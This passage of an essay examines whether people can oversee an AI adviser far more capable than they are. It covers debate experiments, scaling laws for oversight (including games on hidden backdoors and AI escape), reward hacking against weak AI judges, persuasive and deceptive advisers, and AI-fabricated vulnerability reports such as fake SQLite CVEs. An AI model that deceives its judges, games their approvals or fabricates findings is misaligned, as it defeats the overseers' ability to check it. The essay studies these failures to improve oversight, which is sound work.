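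By Rahman and colleagues' counts, judges with a single adviser rejected 37 per cent of its false claims and 16 per cent of its true ones, a discrimination (the difference between the two rates) of 0.21. If they had ignored the adviser and kept their first opinions, they would have rejected 61 per cent of the false claims and 38 per cent of the true ones, a discrimination of 0.23. The adviser made them more willing to accept claims, both true and false, but no better at telling which were true. After a debate, discrimination was about 0.40.

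Judges with mainstream views did especially badly with a single adviser. In 76 sessions, they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. They gave up the right answer in 46 of those sessions. Sceptical judges became somewhat more accurate with either design, and the difference between the designs was not statistically significant for them.

Hearing a second adviser helps, but judges in these experiments still reached the wrong verdict after 30 to 42 per cent of debates. Pooling their votes helped a little. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups whose votes were weighted by each member's confidence were right 65 per cent of the time after a debate. Letting the members discuss the case afterwards did not make them more accurate (63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it). Chiang and colleagues also found that discussion did not help groups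 spot an algorithm's mistakes.

### Using a weaker AI as the judge

Carro and colleagues found that handing the judging to an older AI it trusts, as a listing body might be tempted to do, is less reliable than using people. Debate raised the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.2, from 85 to 90 per cent, but most of the other AI judges did not clearly improve and some got worse. On panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

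Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model ruled on the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, where it made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong solution.

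In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarized the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, an objection such as "this program fails on the input 7" gives the judge a test to run, and a listing body could ask a rival adviser for objections that its own staff can test. A single written critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

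### What happens as the gap widens

The enforcer would be much further ahead of its judges than any of these advisers were. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight gets worse as the gap grows. They had language models of different abilities play against each other in four games, with one side trying to get something past the other. They then rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess uses. If the deceiver is *d* points better at a game than the overseer, the overseer's chance of winning is

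1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A gap of 400 points leaves the overseer with about a 9 per cent chance, and a gap of 800 leaves it with 1 per cent.

General ability raises skill faster in some games than in others, so the same gap in general ability can be harmless in one game and disastrous in another. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance that oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming that people could use the best number of intermediate AIs, each supervising the next stronger one.

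| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a war game | 9.4% |

Debate did best because, in the main test, better judges won more often but better debaters did not. Even so, its estimated success rate is close to 50%, and all four estimates fall further as the gap between the judge and the AI grows.

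These figures are not reliable forecasts for a listing body. All the players, including the judges, were AIs, and the debate game assumed that the debaters would not work together to deceive the judge. The hidden backdoors were often obvious to people. I put more weight on the differences between the games than on the percentages, because those differences suggest that how an enforcer has to present its claims could matter as much as how far ahead of its judges it is.

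### Training that rewards persuasion

A strong adviser can become misleading without planning to deceive anyone. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and a wrong answer that looks right earns the same rating as a right one. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that such training did not make models better at the tasks tested, but people working under time limits accepted their wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming tasks.

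In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in mathematics using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. As training went on, the judge approved more and more of the model's answers while fewer of them were correct. A still weaker judge was fooled sooner. When the researchers added a critic that earned points for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

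Kenton and colleagues also limited the critic to 150 words, because in early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length. They acknowledge that a limit this short can keep a critic from explaining a subtle point.

An enforcer trained on a listing body's approvals would therefore gradually learn what the members find convincing. A rising approval rate could then mean that the enforcer was getting worse.

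### How persuasive AI already is

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. In text conversations about British policy, AI moved listeners' opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8, even though they had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

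The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The listeners were survey participants with no responsibility for the outcome, and a listing body with staff to check facts should do better. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so the body might benefit from a second vote after a delay, which could come out differently.

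Presentation can sway judges even when both sides get to speak. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mock debate about a detective story in which changes in style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Experience with an adviser does not necessarily protect people either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to accept the reliable AI's advice 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable AI's advice 21 per cent of the time. Among those who never learned the answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and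 the AI's record made no significant difference.

A listing body gets no such feedback from successful bans, so its members could work with the enforcer for years and still be in much the same position as the people who never learned the answers.

### Arguments with no visible flaw

Even when a judge has plenty of time, an honest critic and no weakness for rhetoric, a dishonest adviser may win by splitting a false case into many small steps, only one of which is wrong, so that nobody can find the wrong one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

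Suppose, for example, that an adviser falsely claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The adviser divides the possible smaller factors into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. A critic would have to locate the factor to identify the false assertion, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that there is no known efficient method of factoring large numbers. The adviser may not know which assertion is false either, in which case questioning it would not help. A judge who checked 1,000 ranges at random would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the error.

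A judge can use a quick test to show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, but may have no such test for a long argument about how a new pathogen would spread.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes that the critic estimate how likely each step of an argument is to be true, instead of pointing to the wrong step. The adviser then has to show that the estimates are off. The critic can therefore doubt a conclusion without faulting any single step. For example, if an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 per cent.

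This hurts honest advisers, because a true argument of the same length would look just as doubtful. An enforcer whose claim was true would need an argument that held up despite small doubts about its individual steps, perhaps because several separate lines of evidence supported the conclusion.

Other proposals have an algorithm do most of the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes protocols in which the algorithm needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim. These protocols have mathematical guarantees, but people still have to get those few judgments right.

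### Proof as the best case for the judge

Mathematics is one field where a weak judge can reliably check a far stronger reasoner. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a computer language for proofs. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day, although nobody could have read it in that time.

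They could do this because it was a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and confirming that it does takes none of the genius that may be needed to find the step. Similarly, a beginner who knows how the chess pieces move can confirm that a grandmaster's game contains only legal moves and ends in checkmate.

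A small program can therefore check the work of a far more capable reasoner without understanding anything about prime numbers. Persuasion and time pressure do not affect it, and it checks every step, so it would catch a single false one among 17 million. A checker that works properly accepts every valid proof and rejects every invalid one, which gives it a discrimination of 1.

People still have to trust the checker, and Lean has had at least one bug that undermined its soundness. To deal with this, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two of these came with formal proofs that they could not accept a false proof. All of them worked on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

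People also have to check that the computer has proved what they think it has. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so *a*, *b* and *c* can all be zero, which makes the statement false. In October OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

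This was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

### Why danger claims rarely take this form

An AI enforcer might claim that a new method of DNA synthesis would let a small laboratory make a pandemic virus, and that the method should therefore be banned. Nobody has a vetted formal definition of a small laboratory. Experiments could show whether the method works with ordinary equipment. They could also show whether the virus would spread between people, but nobody should run that experiment. Whether anyone would misuse the method depends on what people want and whether the police would catch them. How much risk justifies a ban is a choice on which reasonable people disagree.

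The enforcer could still write a formal proof that if certain assumptions hold, the chance of a catastrophe is above one in 500 per decade. A checker could confirm every line, but it would not test the assumptions, which is where a dishonest enforcer would put its falsehood. If the assumptions have only a 60 per cent chance of all being true, a flawless proof guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 60 per cent likely.

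Such a proof would stop the enforcer from hiding an error in the reasoning, so members could spend all their time on the assumptions. There might be few enough for a panel to work through, and an independent laboratory could test some of them. But members would have to judge the rest the way people judged the claims about masks and mirror life, with similar chances of being misled.

Danger claims come closest to proof when they concern software flaws, because the enforcer can often supply a program that exploits the flaw and let people run it themselves.

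## Registries and officials that already receive machine-made danger claims

People who maintain widely used software already receive danger claims from AI systems every day. Somebody has an AI examine a program's source code, the AI reports a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and the maintainers decide whether the flaw is real and serious enough to publish. If they publish it, public registries list it. A listing doesn't ban anything, and no AI enforces it. But companies and governments use the lists to decide what to repair first, so they waste work on false entries and leave people exposed to flaws that aren't listed.

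### How a flaw gets onto the list

The main registry, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each known flaw a number. Hundreds of organizations, called numbering authorities, can issue these numbers. The American nonprofit MITRE runs the registry with government money and issues numbers for software whose makers are not numbering authorities.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how maintainers handle security reports at curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads the project. A finder sends a private report, and a team of seven experienced maintainers spends anywhere from hours to days on it. They dismiss most reports quickly. If one seems to have merit, they question the finder, run any test code, write a fix and agree on how severe the flaw is. The project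 is its own numbering authority, so it then issues the CVE number and publishes the details with the repaired version.

Most flaws also get a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines factors such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and how much damage could follow. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the curl team doesn't believe in these scores and uses four levels, from low to critical.

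Finally, the record enters the National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's analysts used to check each record and add to it. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a report for the security company JFrog, writes that this safeguard ended in February 2024, when a surge of reports led NIST to all but stop its deeper analysis.

### A flood of false claims, then of true ones

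In May 2025 someone sent curl a report of a "novel exploit" in its handling of a web protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. Stenberg told a conference that the function named in the report did not exist, that the debugger session was fake, and that he wasted "far too much time" finding this out (Brockmeier 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

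Many more such reports followed. Stenberg estimated that the share describing a real vulnerability fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. The project paid finders between $500 and $10,000, and Stenberg suspected that people were sending in whatever an AI produced, hoping to be paid. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026, a decision Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

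The false reports then nearly disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of them as vulnerabilities, as large a share as before the flood. By late May the rate was four to five times that of 2024, or more than one a day, according to a post collected with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). About ten arrived each day during one stretch in October, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

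Ending the payments may have helped, but better AI probably explains more of the change. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

### What happened to flaws that an AI called confirmed

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it, so someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the results in May. The model listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the last was an ordinary bug.

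This account comes only from the team whose code was under review, which has some interest in keeping the list of flaws short. But the maintainers cannot easily suppress a real flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, notes that the CVE programme has an appeals process, and that if curl refuses to issue a CVE number for a real vulnerability, somebody else will.

Five claims are also too few to measure a model's accuracy. If one in five held up, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", but a later report weakens that judgment. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new scanner, reported a vulnerability that Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, calls one of the worst in curl in a long time. A malicious server could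 make curl run the attacker's code.

The flaw was intricate, but Tong's report included a complete software environment in which anyone could reproduce it, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. Deciding how dangerous it was took a different kind of judgment. An attacker would need the victim to upload a file of roughly the right size and would have to predict how the victim's computer arranged its memory. The maintainers thought an attempt would most likely cause a crash, so they rated the flaw's severity high instead of critical.

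The project then joined Anthropic's scanning programme, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The AI scanner correctly found a problem in the code in 41 of 45 cases, but the maintainers thought only five were dangerous enough to list. Many of the others needed a sequence of commands that nobody was likely to use. In the one completely wrong case, the scanner had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A registry that accepted an enforcer's fix along with its danger claim would face the same risk.

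The 11 per cent also depends on the maintainers' threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which they had recently raised for low-severity cases. They could set that threshold themselves because they could check what the code did. In the listing body's terms, they judged the likelihood of misuse and the acceptable risk on facts they had confirmed.

### Checking costs far more than claiming

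Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), quote the security firm Contrast Security on an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, some 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. Contrast Security has products to sell, but the imbalance fits Stenberg's experience with curl, where each report takes hours to days to assess and a good report takes longer than a bad one.

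Overload strengthens an adviser's real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, but at curl it has so far made the reviewers stricter. They have raised the threshold for listing, and since 26 October they have asked finders to submit all reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders can help. Attackers can also read these reports, which gives them slightly longer to exploit each flaw. Stenberg sees no way to avoid this, so the project still handles flaws of high or critical severity in private. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that ignoring AI-made reports altogether would betray curl's users, because so many of the reports are correct.

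By contrast, the team that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers and on Android phones, lists vulnerabilities very broadly. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports about 500 CVEs for each release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 for version 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. In July the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026).

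Each listing follows a repair that maintainers made to the code, so these are not blind approvals. But most concern minor flaws or obsolete parts of the kernel, and any fix for a weakness that affects security can produce a listing. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at Akamai, suggested that administrators might stop reviewing the entries one by one and update all their machines every week. Approving everything is sensible in this case because an unnecessary update usually does little harm, but an unnecessary ban on a medical technology could do a great deal.

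The kernel's maintainers have also changed their minds about secrecy. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* traces the complaint to researchers running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws. On the Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* page, the maintainers now tell people to treat any bug they find with AI as public. If one person's AI can find a flaw, an attacker's probably can too, so keeping it quiet protects few people. An AI enforcer far ahead of every other AI would have a better reason for secrecy, but nobody else could confirm its claim by finding the danger independently.

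Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relays Torvalds's suggestion in November that the worst of the flood may be over. But the backlog remains large. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same month that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Only about 4 per cent were marked as fixed, though maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger didn't record.

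### The flaws that never existed

In late July 2026, a new account on the code-sharing site GitHub published a batch of security advisories, most of them about SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers. Several dozen had CVE numbers. The National Vulnerability Database soon listed some of them as critical, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds its own assessments to CVE records, agreed. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, first gave one of them the maximum score of 10, then cut it to 7.6.

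Berger and colleagues at JFrog downloaded the versions of SQLite named in the advisories, compared the claims with the code and ran the supposed demonstrations. None of the demonstrations they ran caused a crash. One advisory described a function that SQLite's developers added years after the version in question. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third listed a new version as the fix, but the relevant file had not changed. Of the account's 55 advisories, 54 were fabricated, apparently written by AI, and one described a real bug.

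If the registry accepted the whole batch, as it seems to have done with everything the account submitted, its decisions did not distinguish true claims from false ones.

Some of these could have been caught without deep knowledge, since anyone who opened the file could have seen that it had no line 3,555. But Berger found that no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce a flaw. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other authorities that number flaws in other people's software trust submitters to have checked their own claims, because the authorities often lack the money, the software or the details to check them.

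In *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026), Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, says that MITRE never contacted the project. He complains that MITRE accepts a CVE from anybody without validation but demands validation before removing one. Others on the forum suggested that SQLite become its own CVE numbering authority, as curl had done. Hipp looked at the requirements and declined, saying that he already had enough process in his life.

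People corrected the record quickly once they checked the advisories. Hipp raised the alarm on 29 July, JFrog published its tests on 30 July, and MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July. The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the advisories through Claude, which concluded that they were fabrications. These checks were possible because SQLite's code is public and anyone can run it.

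The curl team reviewed the danger claims it received, while MITRE only assigned numbers to them. The claims were of the same kind, so the difficulty of the subject does not explain the difference. The curl team could run a demonstration, spent the hours needed to do so, and would have to live with the consequences of ignoring a real flaw or "repairing" an imaginary one. Nobody who processed the requests at MITRE had to maintain SQLite. The faked debugger session of 2025 had already shown that a demonstration helps only if somebody runs it.

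The invented flaws were also crude. A capable enforcer trying to deceive a listing body would not cite a line of code that doesn't exist. The SQLite episode therefore shows that such fabrications can get past a reviewer who doesn't check them, but it isn't evidence of how well careful reviewers would do against a skilled liar.

### What NIST and CISA did about the volume

By then, NIST had already stopped trying to analyse every record. In April 2026 it began to concentrate on flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and flaws in software that the federal government uses or considers critical. This leaves its analysts more time for the claims that matter most to the government. Other flaws still enter the national database, but without NIST's own analysis, so readers can't assume that anyone there has checked a given entry.

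The first of those groups comes from a CISA catalogue. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, a clear remedy and reliable evidence that somebody has already exploited it. The last condition makes it much harder to get a false claim listed, because nobody can exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. But CISA can wait for evidence of harm only because most software attacks are survivable. A listing body that waited for someone to release an engineered pathogen would act too late.

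Neither change requires anyone to reproduce a flaw before it gets a CVE number. In 2025 CISA declared that the CVE programme should move from an era of growth to one of quality. Less than a year later, CISA endorsed critical ratings in its own assessments for flaws that did not exist.

### Officials who rarely overrule a score

Government staff also receive machine-made warnings about people, and they usually have less time and less technical knowledge than a software maintainer. From 2014, clerks in Polish job centres asked each unemployed person a set of questions, and a program used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100, because they lacked time, feared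 trouble with their supervisors and believed the computer was objective.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year. The tribunal objected that the government had used a ministerial regulation to specify what data to collect, when it needed an act of parliament. The clerks' passivity was not the legal problem.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation found that officers left the level unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

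Some of those scores were badly wrong. The New York Times reported in 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Most women in the system are in the lower categories, so even a good scoring system would put many of those later killed there. These figures do not show that the scores were poor overall, or that the officers should have known better.

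Like approval rates, override rates don't show whether staff overruled the right scores. They can also undercount disagreement. A clerk who thinks a profile is unfair might change an answer on the form until the program gives a better profile, and this would count as agreement in the statistics. Still, a rate below 1 per cent among clerks with little time is much lower than that of the Wisconsin judge, who went against the bail recommendation in about a quarter of cases. The judge was personally responsible for each decision and heard about each defendant from sources other than the score.

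### When the law treats the score as the decision

Europe's highest court has considered a version of the claim that human control exists only on paper. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it made no decisions, since the bank accepted or refused customers.

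The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency would say it hadn't decided anything. Such decisions are lawful only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary or a law authorizes them. People generally have a right to contest them and to have a human intervene.

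The court considered who held real authority, not just formal authority. The German judges who referred the case had found that a bad score led to a refusal in almost every case. The rule protects individuals and would not apply to a ban on a technology, but its reasoning easily extends to one. If a listing body almost always banned what the enforcer called dangerous, the enforcer's claim would be the real decision. It would need to be explained, and affected companies should be able to challenge it.

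However, the court did not define "strongly", and a bank that checks every score and follows nearly all of them looks much the same from outside as a bank that checks none.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring and police assessments of who may become a victim of crime. Companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

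Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This guards against one careless reviewer, but two people who compare the same blurred photographs may well make the same mistake.

The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

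Article 14 gives overseers the means to disagree, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether they notice wrong outputs. Awareness alone may achieve little, since telling people to verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect in Skitka's flight simulator. A police force could train its officers, give them full authority to change a score and document all of this correctly, and still not know how many of the system's mistakes they would catch.

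## Ways to keep human judgment independent, and how each has fared

Warning reviewers about automation bias does little by itself. Stronger measures control when reviewers see the AI's verdict, who argues against it, where the evidence comes from and what happens if the reviewers cannot decide. Researchers have tested some of these measures in experiments and governments have tried others, but nobody has tried any of them with an adviser far more capable than every reviewer.

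### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. They received advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

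When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With forcing, these figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People with no AI were right 49 per cent of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger trial that randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge classroom problems either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was misleading, those who judged first gave the right final answer 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for the others. They copied the bad advice completely in 25.8 per cent of cases, while the others did so in 46.8 per cent. When the advice was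 good, the two groups did about equally well.

The benefit of judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can disappear once people see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people judge defendants from witness statements. In one case the AI contradicted the statements. Among people who gave their own judgment first, 66 per cent were right before they saw the AI's verdict, but only 43 per cent were right after they saw it and could revise their answer. That was not significantly better than the 34 per cent among people who saw the AI's verdict first. Few people adopted the wrong verdict. Most of those who gave up the right answer changed it to "medium" probability of guilt.

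A listing body should therefore make the first vote matter. For example, it could publish the sealed votes afterwards and require members who change their vote to name the evidence that persuaded them.

Another option is to have members work on parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but produced no significant gain on those it got wrong. People who answered sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this imbalance.

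All these methods protect the judgment people already have, but don't improve it. If members can do no better than chance at predicting whether a new virus would spread, a sealed vote won't make them more accurate. They could still record in advance how much risk they would accept and which test results would change their minds, since neither requires them to understand virology as well as the enforcer does.

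### An appointed opponent

A listing body could also appoint someone to argue against every danger claim. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), where 350 people in 120 groups used an algorithm's help to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In some groups, a language model played devil's advocate. It challenged either the algorithm's prediction or the group's majority opinion, and it either asked a few questions at the start or joined in throughout.

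Only the interactive advocate that argued against the algorithm made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. Advocates that argued against the majority had no clear effect. The successful advocate also led to longer discussions, in which it asked people to state their assumptions and consider facts they had skipped.

This is weak evidence. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the study tested four kinds of advocate. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance of at least one such result by luck. No advocate significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions. The improvement also came mostly from cases like those the algorithm had been trained on, whereas a claim about an unbuilt technology is by definition unfamiliar.

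Group members may also dislike the procedure that helps them most. Groups with the successful advocate rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. When advocates repeated themselves, some groups ignored them.

An appointed opponent objects to true and false claims alike, so an objection alone is not evidence against the claim. Members learn only from objections they can check. As the enforcer's lead in knowledge grows, a human opponent will find fewer real flaws, and the body will need an AI to play the role.

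### Rival AI advisers

Disclosure theory supports using advisers with opposed interests and equal access to the evidence. In experiments on AI debate, judges did better with two advisers than with one. But a second adviser is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the enforcer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

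The effect on forecasts is stark. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. When *N* equally accurate advisers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

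independent advisers. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 on estimation problems, which makes 30 answers from different small models worth only 1.65 independent ones.

Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not reliably select that answer.

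The average correlation can also make a panel of AIs look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more often than a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted. Shared mistakes like these would be the most dangerous for a listing body, because no adviser would disagree.

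Estimates of the correlation vary a lot, depending on how answers are marked and which models are compared. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a correlation between six companies' models of 0.43 under one way of marking the answers and 0.21 under another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and weaker, openly available ones. Including a weaker AI could therefore add more independent evidence, though it would also make more mistakes. This trade-off is awkward for a listing body because a rival capable enough to follow the enforcer's reasoning is also more likely to share its errors.

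Asking the enforcer the same question repeatedly is no substitute for a rival. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined questions that an older model, GPT-4.1, had answered 50 times each. On hard science questions where at least 80 per cent of the model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

A rival may also trust the enforcer's evidence too easily. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) reported 16,572 audits in which language models looked for security flaws in programs, with notes from another analysis tool, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check was present raised the share of real flaws the models missed by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the models looked for the check and found it.

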